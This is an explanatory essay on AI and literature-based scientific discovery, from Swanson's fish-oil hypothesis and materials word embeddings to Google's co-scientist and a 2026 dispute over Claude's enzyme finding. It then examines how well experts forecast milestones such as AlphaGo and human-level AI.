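Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found the classic example in 1986, mostly by reading. In Raynaud's syndrome, small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. One group of papers reported that patients tended to have thick blood, sticky platelets and over-reactive vessels. Another group reported that fish oil made blood thinner, platelets less sticky and vessels less reactive. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other. Swanson put the findings together and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

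In 1989 Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 patients with Raynaud's. It delayed attacks in the cold for patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not for the others. This small trial partly supported the hypothesis.

Swanson reasoned that if A affects B, and B affects C, then A may affect C. But almost everything in medicine is connected to almost everything else through some B. "Blood" alone would link fish oil to hundreds of diseases. Swanson and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, Arrowsmith, that listed the terms two sets of papers had in common, but a person still had to decide which links were worth testing. Later systems tried to rank the links automatically.

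### From p53 to IBM Watson

In 2014, Scott Spangler of IBM and colleagues at IBM and Baylor College of Medicine applied the idea to cancer biology. The protein p53 helps stop damaged cells from becoming tumours. Enzymes called kinases can change its activity by attaching a phosphate group to it, and the team wanted to know which of the hundreds of human kinases do this. Their program compared the words that papers used about each kinase and linked kinases with similar descriptions in a network. It then spread a score outwards from the kinases already known to act on p53, so a kinase ranked highly if papers described it in similar words to the known ones.

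When the team gave the program only papers published up to 2003, it assigned high ranks to most of the p53 kinases that laboratories found over the following decade. Unlike many later groups, the team also tested its predictions in the laboratory. Byung-Kwon Choi and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2018 that experiments on the top-ranked candidates had identified six likely p53 kinases. They studied one, NEK2, in detail and showed that it inhibits p53.

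IBM used the p53 work to promote Watson, the system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson had at least one more scientific success. Nadine Bakkar and colleagues at the Barrow Neurological Institute in Phoenix used it to rank proteins by how closely the literature on them resembled the literature on proteins linked to ALS, a fatal nerve disease. They found that five of the top ten proteins, which nobody had connected with ALS before, were altered in patients' tissue.

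Even so, the health news site STAT reported in April 2019 that IBM had stopped selling Watson for Drug Discovery because of weak sales. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health division to an investment firm. Watson's worst publicity concerned a different product, which recommended cancer treatments. Weak sales are poor evidence of whether the drug discovery product's rankings were any good, because a better list of candidates probably saves only a small part of the cost of a drug, most of which goes on testing.

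### Words as lists of numbers

Spangler's team chose in advance what to look for: kinases, and one protein. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, need no such choice. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published a fast way of learning them, Word2vec, in 2013. The version used for materials, called skip-gram, works like this:

1. Every word starts with two random lists of numbers, one for its role as the target and one for its role as a neighbour of other words.
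2. The program takes a target word from a text, say "LiCoO₂" (a battery material), and a real neighbour, say "cathode".
3. It multiplies the target's list by the neighbour's list, position by position, and adds up the products. A formula turns the sum into a probability that the two words belong together.
4. Gradient descent adjusts both lists to raise that probability, and lowers it for words drawn at random.

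LiCoO₂ and LiMn₂O₄ both appear near "cathode" and "electrochemical", so training makes their lists of numbers more similar. The program treats both formulas as arbitrary strings of characters, with no built-in information about lithium.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cosine = (sum of the products) / (length of list 1 × length of list 2)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If each word had only two numbers and "thermoelectric" were (3, 4), its length would be 5.

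- Material A is (8, 6), with a length of 10. The products add up to 24 + 24 = 48, and 48 / (5 × 10) = 0.96.
- Material B is (4, −3), with a length of 5. The products add up to 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0.

A points in nearly the same direction as "thermoelectric" and B is unrelated to it. The highest possible value is 1.

### What the abstracts contained

For *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues collected 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018 in more than 1,000 journals. They trained on about 1.5 million of these, after a separate program removed the rest as irrelevant to inorganic materials. The team had trained that program on roughly a thousand abstracts they labeled by hand, but they supplied no facts about any material.

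The program gave each of about 500,000 words and phrases a list of 200 numbers. The five materials with lists closest to that of LiCoO₂, a lithium-battery cathode material, were all lithium-battery cathode materials too. Subtracting the list for NiFe from the list for "ferromagnetic" and adding the list for IrMn gave a result closest to "antiferromagnetic", which correctly describes IrMn. The program solved about half of such analogies. When the team plotted the chemical elements by their lists, related elements clustered together, roughly as they do in the periodic table.

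As with AlexNet, learned features beat hand-designed ones. The team used the elements' lists of numbers to predict how much energy about 10,000 crystals release when they form. The average error was 0.056 electronvolts per atom, compared with 0.1 in an earlier study that used hand-designed features. The same method did much worse on the materials analogies when trained on all of Wikipedia, even though that was about ten times as much text.

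The team then turned to thermoelectric materials, which convert heat into electricity. They ranked compounds by their closeness to the word "thermoelectric" and removed every compound that shared an abstract with that word or with other telltale terms, such as "Seebeck". In their first test, this left 7,663 candidates.

CsAgGa₂Se₄ was one of the highest-ranked compounds even though it never appeared beside the word "thermoelectric". It scored well because it appears near words such as "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which also appear near known thermoelectrics. This is Swanson's A–B–C pattern with many Bs, each weighted by how often it occurs. Anubhav Jain, who led the project, told his employer, Berkeley Lab, that he had expected the program to describe past work but not to make new connections.

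### Three tests

The first test compared the ranking with computed values of the power factor, which measures how much electrical power a material can deliver from a temperature difference. The top ten candidates averaged 40.8 in the standard units, compared with 11.5 for all candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. But the power factor does not account for how well a material conducts heat, and a good thermoelectric must conduct it poorly. The full measure, zT, is the power factor times the temperature, divided by the thermal conductivity.

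Second, the team compared the ranking with laboratory measurements of 83 materials. They used rank correlation, which is 100% if two lists have the same order and 0% if the orders are unrelated. The ranking's correlation was 59% with the measured power factors and 52% with the measured zT values. The computed power factors from the first test had a correlation of only 31% with the measured ones. This is a good result for the word embeddings, but it also means that the first test judged them against a poor standard. The 83 materials were not predictions, because they came from a collection of thermoelectric measurements, and the abstracts could already have linked many of them to the word "thermoelectric".

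The third test went back in time. The team trained 18 separate models, each on abstracts from before a cutoff year between 2001 and 2018, and recorded how many of each model's top 50 candidates later appeared in an abstract with a thermoelectric keyword. On average, the picks were eight times as likely to do so within five years as a randomly chosen unstudied material. (Berkeley Lab's press release gives four times, but the paper gives eight.)

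The most quoted success comes from the model that used only abstracts from before 2009. Its top five had mixed fates:

| Compound | What had happened by 2019 |
|---|---|
| CuGaTe₂ | A 2012 paper reported high efficiency; now among the best thermoelectrics |
| ReS₂ | Suggested as a good thermoelectric 8–9 years after the prediction |
| CdIn₂Te₄ | Suggested as a good thermoelectric 8–9 years after the prediction |
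| HgZnTe | Not studied; contains toxic mercury |
| SmInO₃ | Not studied; contains expensive elements, and fell in the ranking as the model read more |

CuGaTe₂ is a clear success. A researcher with this list in 2009 could have tested it about three years before the paper came out. The other two successes are weaker because they rest on published suggestions rather than measurements.

### What the historical test rewards

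In the third test, a compound counted as a success if its name later appeared with the right keyword in an abstract, even one reporting a disappointing result. Tshitoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle negation, but they argue that abstracts mostly emphasise positive findings.

Random selection is also a weak baseline, because chemists don't search for thermoelectrics at random. Almost all good ones have a band gap, a property found in semiconductors but not in ordinary metals. Against random materials with a computed band gap, the model's advantage dropped from eight times to three, so the textbook rule of choosing materials with a band gap accounts for a factor of about 2.7. The model's picks were not compared with a list of 50 compounds drawn up by a specialist.

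"Unstudied" meant only that the collected abstracts did not describe a compound as a thermoelectric. When the team searched by hand, they found that researchers had already studied 48 of the final model's top 150 predictions in papers outside the collection. The model had picked out compounds that interested researchers without having seen their work, but about a third of its top predictions weren't new.

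A more troubling possibility is that the model predicts which materials researchers will try next, not which ones will work. Jamshid Sourati and James Evans of the University of Chicago examined this in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. They built a network that linked each paper's authors to the materials and properties it mentioned, then had a program take random walks through it. A walk might go from "thermoelectric" to a scientist who had written about thermoelectrics, then to another material the same scientist had studied. If walks from a property often reached a material, somebody already had the knowledge to connect the two.

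Adding people in this way improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400% over models that used only the content of papers. Sourati and Evans attribute the gain to predicting what scientists themselves would predict. The result shows that a model can score well on this type of historical test by guessing researchers' habits, though it doesn't prove that the 2019 model succeeded for that reason. Forecasting a discovery that is about to happen anyway brings it forward only a little. So Sourati and Evans also reversed their method to look for plausible hypotheses that no group of scientists was well placed to think of. Those might be more useful, but the historical test can hardly assess them, because they were chosen as ideas nobody was about to try.

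### Repeats and laboratory checks

Another group, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), repeated the historical test in *Predicting the future applications of any stoichiometric inorganic material*. They trained the 2019 method on literature up to 2001 and checked what had happened to its top 50 picks by 2019. About 30% of the thermoelectric picks had been reported as thermoelectrics, as had 26% of the picks for dielectrics (insulators used in capacitors) and 62% of those for solar cells. The method clearly has some predictive value, although about 35 of the 50 thermoelectric picks had still not been reported as thermoelectrics after 18 years.

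Wu's team also pointed out that Word2vec has no list of numbers for a compound that isn't in its texts, so it can't rank a new one. They trained a second network to produce the list by reading the compound's formula character by character. For 21 materials that first appeared in one journal's abstracts in 2022, the network's top choice among 14 applications matched the published one for 16 of them. This is an easier test of discovery than it sounds, because chemists often make a new material with an application in mind, and its formula may resemble those of older materials with the same use.

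No group appears to have published a systematic laboratory test of the 50 thermoelectric candidates that the team released in 2019. The closest evidence comes from other materials. *Composition-property extrapolation for compositionally complex solid solutions based on word embeddings* (2024) compared a ranking from word embeddings with measurements of metal mixtures that speed up chemical reactions, and found a correlation of 0.89 under specific conditions. However, the method relied on measurements from simpler mixtures as well as text. *Iterative Corpus Refinement for Materials Property Prediction Based on Scientific Texts* (2025) also reports predictions that agree with experimental data, based on a small set of relevant papers chosen for each problem.

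### Predicting results in neuroscience

Large language models have since replaced simple word embeddings. Tshitoyan and colleagues had expected models that interpret words in context to do better, partly because they can handle negation.

A 2024 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, led from University College London by Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues, tested whether language models could predict the results of neuroscience studies. Their benchmark, BrainBench, pairs each original abstract with a version in which an expert has changed the result but not the background or methods, for example by swapping an increase for a decrease. The version to which a model assigns the higher probability counts as its answer. Language models averaged 81% correct and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63%, while guessing would give 50%.

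The team looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. When they removed the background and methods, accuracy fell sharply, so the models were using more than the sentence with the result. In a follow-up, Luo and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers alone, and it matched the human experts.

BrainBench improves on the 2019 study by providing a serious comparison with experts. But the task is still to choose between two finished answers to a question that someone else thought worth asking. The answer counted as correct is the one the journal published, so if a field tends to publish results that fit its expectations, a model that has learned those expectations will score well.

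### Google's AI co-scientist

In February 2025 Google introduced AI co-scientist, a system that proposes its own hypotheses. It runs several copies of the Gemini language model in different roles. Some search the literature and suggest hypotheses, others criticise them, and others compare them in pairs and give them ratings like those of chess players. The system then revises the leading hypotheses and repeats the comparisons.

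José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London gave Google's system a problem they had already solved, but whose solution they had not yet published. Some parasitic DNA turns up in many species of bacteria, although the viruses that carry DNA between bacteria usually infect only a few. The team had spent years discovering that the parasites make their own shells and attach tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different hosts. The system ranked that explanation first after two days. Penadés told the BBC that he had asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and that Google said it didn't.

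*New Scientist* then reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same group that already described how the parasites take viruses' tails. Penadés agreed that the pieces had already been published and said the system had put them together. The achievement looks much closer to Swanson's than to solving the problem from scratch, and the system had a shorter step left to make than the first reports implied.

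Gary Peltz's group at Stanford also tested the co-scientist in the laboratory on a question whose answer nobody knew, asking it for drug targets to treat liver scarring. Drugs aimed at two of its three targets reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells, while two drugs that Peltz had picked did not. Five drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better than Peltz, and critics told *New Scientist* that the system's suggestions were already known to act against scarring.

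### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026, a public dispute arose over who deserved credit for a discovery made by searching DNA databases. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its language model, Claude, had found the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, was first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in DNA and later became a tool for editing genes.

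Anthropic's scientists gave Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked for interesting new ones. About 950 copies of the model worked for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out some 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One copy found regularly spaced repeats beside an enzyme's gene in viruses that infect bacteria. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that the enzyme was already known, and that the model searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions of the arrangement around it.

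The laboratory evidence was thin. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that the company's scientists put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria, which then made short RNA molecules from them. The scientists had not shown that the enzyme was active, what the system did, or that it could edit genes.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* article, reports that he had shared a draft paper and his dissertation with Claude. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) adds that he had connected Claude to his group's online files and messages. Anthropic replied that it knew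 of no earlier publication of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

Whether the finding was new depends on whether unpublished knowledge counts. Anthropic may well have been the first to describe the whole arrangement in print, but Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that he and others in the field had known about these systems for years. Claude could not have learned that from a search of the literature. Software that reads only published work will keep mistaking known findings for new ones, for the same reason that 48 of the 2019 predictions turned out to be already known.

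No public evidence shows that Claude used Mestre's work. Mestre told CNN that he could not demonstrate that it had, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He thought it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction had played a larger part than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe the records of the search in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, which show that the model identified the repeats as it read the raw DNA. If those records are complete, they explain how it found the pattern, but they can't rule out an influence from its training. Outsiders would need to examine the training data as well. Mestre has a point about human direction, because people who knew the field had chosen the family of enzymes and supplied the examples.

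Anthropic's next result had stronger experimental support. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) describes a search of 15 billion proteins for relatives of the protein that forms vaults, which are hollow, barrel-shaped particles in animal cells. Nobody knows what vaults do. The search found candidates in 29 major groups of bacteria and in viruses that infect them. The company's scientists tried to make some of these proteins in *E. coli*. They purified fifteen, and seven of those assembled into vault-like particles.

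Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, told *Science* that the search result wasn't surprising, because earlier studies had pointed to such proteins in bacteria. He thought the advance was the experiments that showed the particles forming. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults in 1986 and had recently joined the project as an adviser, found it hard to say how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money.

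## Who predicted these results, and how far off were the others?

A few people predicted AlphaGo's victory to within about a year, mostly by extending the trend in the strength of Go programs. Others who knew the field well were off by eight to 19 years. In a survey in the summer of 2016, machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 further milestones. About as many have been reached so far as they expected, but in a different order. For example, their median date for matching the best entrants in a university mathematics contest was 2051, and a program did it in 2025.

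### Forecasts made before AlphaGo

David Levy, a Scottish chess champion who spent most of his life working on game programs, had a good record of predictions about computer chess. In 1968 he bet £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. He later predicted that a program would first beat a reigning world champion in 1997, the year Deep Blue did. For Go, he predicted a date around 2035, and he explained why in *The Games Computers Play*, a HuffPost article he wrote the month before the match with Lee.

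Levy based his forecast partly on the number of possible moves and partly on the nature of expert knowledge. Strong Go players say that one side's stones have "better shape", but they can't explain or measure this for a programmer. Levy thought programs would improve slowly if programmers couldn't get such knowledge from experts. That was a sensible forecast for programs built like Deep Blue. But AlphaGo's networks learned to judge positions from recorded games and self-play, so experts didn't have to explain how they judged them.

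Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in 2014 that a machine might win without a head start in "maybe ten years", and added that he didn't like making predictions. *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post with long extracts from the article, includes a similar forecast from 2007 by Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer. Hsu's ten-year estimate was almost exactly right, but he expected the chess method to succeed and doubted that Monte Carlo search would play a significant role.

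A June 2012 poll on when computers would beat people at Go is harder to interpret. The audience was clearly pessimistic, but the show of hands doesn't give a usable date. It took place at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, which had some 33 winners of the association's Turing Award on the guest list. The moderator started at 90 years and counted down in tens, and it's unclear whether "90 years" meant within 90 years or about 90 years from then. A fair number of people chose ten years, and many never raised a hand. When one man chose less than ten years, people laughed. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, had also just warned the audience that everyone but him had been too optimistic about chess around 1980.

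*AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Miles Brundage's essay from the day before the Lee match, includes two better forecasts. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted a superhuman Go program in four years. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage that it would take five years at most.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Forecast | Compared with March 2016 |
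|---|---|---|---|
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu | 2007 | About 2017 | 1 year late |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 | 1 year early |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 | 8 years late |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | 2020 at the latest | Correct |
| David Levy | Before 2016 | About 2035 | 19 years late |

A simple extrapolation from 2012 would have predicted that Go programs would reach the level of the top professionals around 2016. Programs had been gaining roughly one rank a year for decades, and in 2012 the program Zen ranked at about 5 dan on the KGS server. Computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* places the top professionals at about 9 dan on its scale, four ranks higher.

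That calculation was riskier than it looks in hindsight. The rating systems don't match exactly, and progress was uneven. Between about 2000 and 2006, faster processors hardly helped Go programs, which had no good way to use the extra speed until Monte Carlo tree search arrived. Progress slowed again in the years just before AlphaGo, and Brundage thinks Yamashita might have predicted a later date if he had repeated the exercise in 2015.

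### Was AlphaGo's win as sudden as it looked?

Brundage argued that AlphaGo's success seemed sudden partly because DeepMind had put far more resources into the problem than anyone else. He wrote that a fair measure of progress has to adjust for hardware, data and the number of people involved.

He had the best evidence on hardware. The ratings DeepMind had published for AlphaGo on many different machines ranged from about 2,200 Elo points to well over 3,000. Hardware alone produced this gap of 800 points, which means odds of a hundred to one, or roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. The single-computer version that DeepMind tested against other programs had eight graphics chips, and the largest version had 280 of them and 1,920 ordinary processors. By contrast,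 the programs at one computer Go event in November 2014 had run on two-core laptops.

DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people, while only one or two people built Facebook's Go program, darkforest. Darkforest still rose two or three dan in a few months by using neural networks, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. So other programs were already improving quickly in the same way. Brundage also suspected that the large collection of human games had helped AlphaGo.

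He then used the hardware ratings to make a forecast. DeepMind had measured them at two seconds a move. Brundage extended the trend to about five minutes and found that extra thinking time might be enough to bring AlphaGo to Lee's level, so he gave it a very good chance of winning. (He became more cautious later. After scoring his forecasts for 2017, Brundage wrote that he trusted his short-term predictions somewhat less.)

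Hardware can't explain the whole improvement, though. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called the win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage acknowledged that AlphaGo's networks played better than all earlier programs even without tree search, which he considered one of the most interesting findings. AlphaGo Zero later weakened his point about data by playing better without training on human games. DeepMind's method was probably a real advance that would have taken a few more years to reach top-level play with a smaller budget.

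### How long programs took to cross the human range

Whether a jump is sudden also depends on where the measurement starts. AI Impacts (2020) published a series of studies on how long programs took to move from one level of human skill to another.

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 50 years |
| Draughts (checkers) | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
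| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 21 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The starting dates are rough. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses that programs could beat beginners by 1987. For StarCraft, Korzekwa relied on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. He also labels the final level "superhuman" in his table, although in the text he claims only that AlphaStar played like a strong professional. The ImageNet figure covers a much narrower range than the others, because anyone can recognise most objects without practice.

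These studies seem to show slow, steady progress, but Go programs improved quickly from strong amateur level to champion level. AlphaGo went from beating a player ranked around 600th in the world to beating the top-ranked player in 19 months. This is consistent with steady progress because the gap between a beginner and a strong amateur is far larger than the gap between a strong amateur and a champion. Forecasters who saw programs spend decades at amateur level could easily have expected the last few ranks to take decades too.

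### What the 2016 survey asked about Go

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 invited, 352 replied. For each of the 32 milestones, a random group of at least 24 respondents estimated when it would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

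This survey's Go question was about learning efficiently, which AlphaGo's victory didn't settle. People sometimes cite the survey as proof that experts expected computers to need another decade or more to win at Go, but the researchers answered in May and June 2016, after Lee had lost. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* asks when a program will defeat the best players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". For comparison, it estimates that Lee had played 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo a hundred million against itself. Even AlphaGo Zero, in its three-day run, played about 98 times Lee's total.

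The forecast for this milestone also depended on how the question was asked. When respondents named the year in which the chance would reach 50%, the median was 8.5 years away. Others gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years, and the published figure, which combines both methods, was 17.6 years. The two methods gave different results for a song good enough for the American Top 40 as well. One group's median date for an even chance was ten years away, but the other group put the probability within ten years at only 27.5%. The dates below come from the first method, which was used in both main attempts to score the survey.

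### Did AlphaStar beat the best StarCraft players?

The StarCraft question was when a program could beat the best human players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". The researchers' median forecast was 2021, which was two years too cautious if AlphaStar's 2019 results count and too optimistic if they don't.

AlphaStar didn't meet the survey's milestone as written, because it never reached the top of the rankings and it received lists of units instead of a picture. In early 2023 Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities counted the milestone as met when he scored the survey, then changed his mind when the writer Scott Alexander objected. Levermore also mentioned that AlphaStar won two of three games against Serral, one of the world's best players, but Serral was playing under heavy restrictions.

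Another commenter replied that the question was only about feasibility, arguing that DeepMind could have trained a second network to turn the picture into lists, and that AlphaStar might have beaten anyone without a speed limit. Training the second network does sound feasible. The claim about speed is less certain, because removing the limit lowered AlphaStar's rating in DeepMind's own trial. The most accurate verdict is that the 2019 system nearly met the prediction but was not shown to meet it.

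### Scoring the survey

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that ten of the 32 milestones had been reached by February 2023 and that the researchers had expected about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The researchers scored 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. If all their dates had been 1.5 times further away, they would have scored 0.26, and if 1.5 times closer, 0.29. Shuffling their dates at random among the milestones gave 0.31, which suggests that they knew something about which tasks were easier.

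Alexander published his own scoring that June in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counted 11 milestones as reached, the same ten plus a high-school history essay good enough for high marks. Levermore had left out the essay because he found no good evidence that ChatGPT's essays earned such marks. One history teacher gave an essay on whaling 5 out of 9, a solid pass. Levermore later agreed that GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably qualified.

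The milestones that both men marked as unmet look rather different in late 2026:

| Milestone | Median date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2020 | Unsettled |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021–22 | Unsettled |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | Probably met in 2020 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | Met in 2025 |
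| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | Partly met |

Atari was probably an oversight. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the usual benchmark. Grace's *Atari early* acknowledged that there are hundreds of Atari games, but argued that researchers had chosen most of the 57 roughly at random, so a good laboratory could probably handle the rest within a year.

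In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on problems from the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously hard math contest for North American university students. The best student had scored 90. The model worked on the problems after the contest and used far more computation than a chatbot uses for an ordinary answer. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that several AI systems earned perfect scores in July 2026 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for younger students.

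The theorem milestone is more demanding. According to the same post, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions by August 2026, with proofs or counterexamples that software had checked. That covers the hardest part of the milestone about 40 years early. But the survey's milestone also requires a system to do such work routinely and to come up with the theorems itself, and solving questions that mathematicians have already posed doesn't demonstrate that.

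Laundry and Angry Birds are unsettled for different reasons. Several companies have shown robots folding clothes, but these demonstrations don't establish that the robots match the quality and speed of the median clothing-store employee, which was the survey's standard. In Alexander's list, the standard is "the best humans", which is higher.

The researchers' most confident mistake was Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. They gave the milestone a 90% chance of being feasible by 2022. Levermore thought nobody had achieved it mainly because no major laboratory had seriously tried. There is an annual contest for Angry Birds programs, and Grace noticed that its website cited the survey as pressure to do better. The survey asked only about feasibility, which is hard to establish when nobody seriously tries, and the milestone may well have been feasible for years.

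Adding Atari and the Putnam to Alexander's list makes 13 milestones. The true total is probably higher, because the 2023 scorings leave out three years of progress in areas such as translation and speech. The researchers had given 28 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being reached by 2026. That implies an expected total of at least 14, which was reasonable. They were much worse at predicting mathematics, which they placed decades away, and they expected faster progress in robotics and some games than occurred.

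### Why the 2022 panel did worse

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and mostly new respondents. Alexander found that nine milestones from this survey arrived earlier than the median forecast, and none arrived on time or late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early.

AI had reached some of the milestones before the 2022 survey began. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker, including a former winner of the World Series of Poker's main event. Respondents' median date for a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2019 in the 2016 survey but 2027 in the 2022 survey.

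Respondents may have erred because they assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about things already done. Alexander tested this with five milestones that he and two other judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. Nobody had reached these milestones at the time of the survey, so the assumption was correct for them, but respondents still expected them to take between four and ten years.

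Alexander suggests that many respondents chose a length of time that sounded right for a hard problem, whatever the year. If researchers always say that an essay-writing program is about six years away, their forecast will be accurate six years before it arrives but far off six months before. He compared the two surveys to see how far the predicted dates had moved. The shift would have been zero if respondents had kept their original dates, and six years, the time between the surveys, if they had repeated the same number of years. The median shift was three years, so some of the 2016 panel's accuracy was probably luck.

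Respondents may also have known little about progress outside their own specialty. A researcher who works on robot arms has little reason to follow poker programs. A few of the "already achieved" milestones were also debatable. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts initially objected to counting the one for writing a sorting program in Python. The question allowed the system only a definition of a sorted list and some examples, but the language model had trained on code that included sorting programs.

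The 2022 panel's forecasts for mathematics improved. Its median date for the Putnam moved from 2051 to 2027, about two years after DeepSeek's result, and its date for publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037. These researchers responded to evidence in some areas but missed what language models were about to do in others.

In a larger 2023 survey (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), 2,778 researchers gave several milestones at least an even chance of being reached by 2028, including an AI system that could build a payment-processing website on its own. Following the field closely doesn't remove the problem. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence gave AI about a 20% chance of writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue by the end of the year. By August, Planned Obsolescence judged that AI had done so "in spirit", although readers doubted that it could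 explain its proofs well enough to write the paper unaided.

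## Did forecasts of human-level AI move?

In surveys that covered poker and the Putnam, researchers also forecast when machines would match people at everything. Their forecasts hardly changed during the years of AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. In 2016 they gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and in 2022 they gave it the same chance by 2060. Little more than a year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

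### Six surveys and three definitions

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field.

The later surveys polled researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues ran the 2016 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports another from late 2019, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers those from 2022 and 2023. The latest, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published in September 2026, but its responses date from December 2024. Most of the figures given here for that survey come from a Hungarian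 news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey date | Respondents (response rate) | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 (about 20%) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
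| 2022 | 738 (17%) | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Same as 2016 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 (10%) | Same as 2016 | 2042 |

(The 2019 row counts only the answers that Zhang's team could use. AI Impacts first gave the 2022 date as 2059.)

The surveys call the 2016 standard high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. It is the most demanding of the three, and Grace's team pointed out that an easier standard should produce an earlier date, other things being equal. The move from 2040 to 2061 between the first two surveys therefore doesn't show that researchers had become more doubtful. People who attend a conference on AGI are also likely to think it is fairly close.

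From 2016 on, a survey's date is the year by which researchers give HLMI a 50% chance on average, rather than the middle answer. Each researcher gave three points, such as the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's points and combined the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the survey's date is 2050, although two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer. Zhang's team combined the curves differently, which moved the 2016 survey's date from 2061 to 2058, so a shift of two or three years between surveys is not evidence that forecasts changed.

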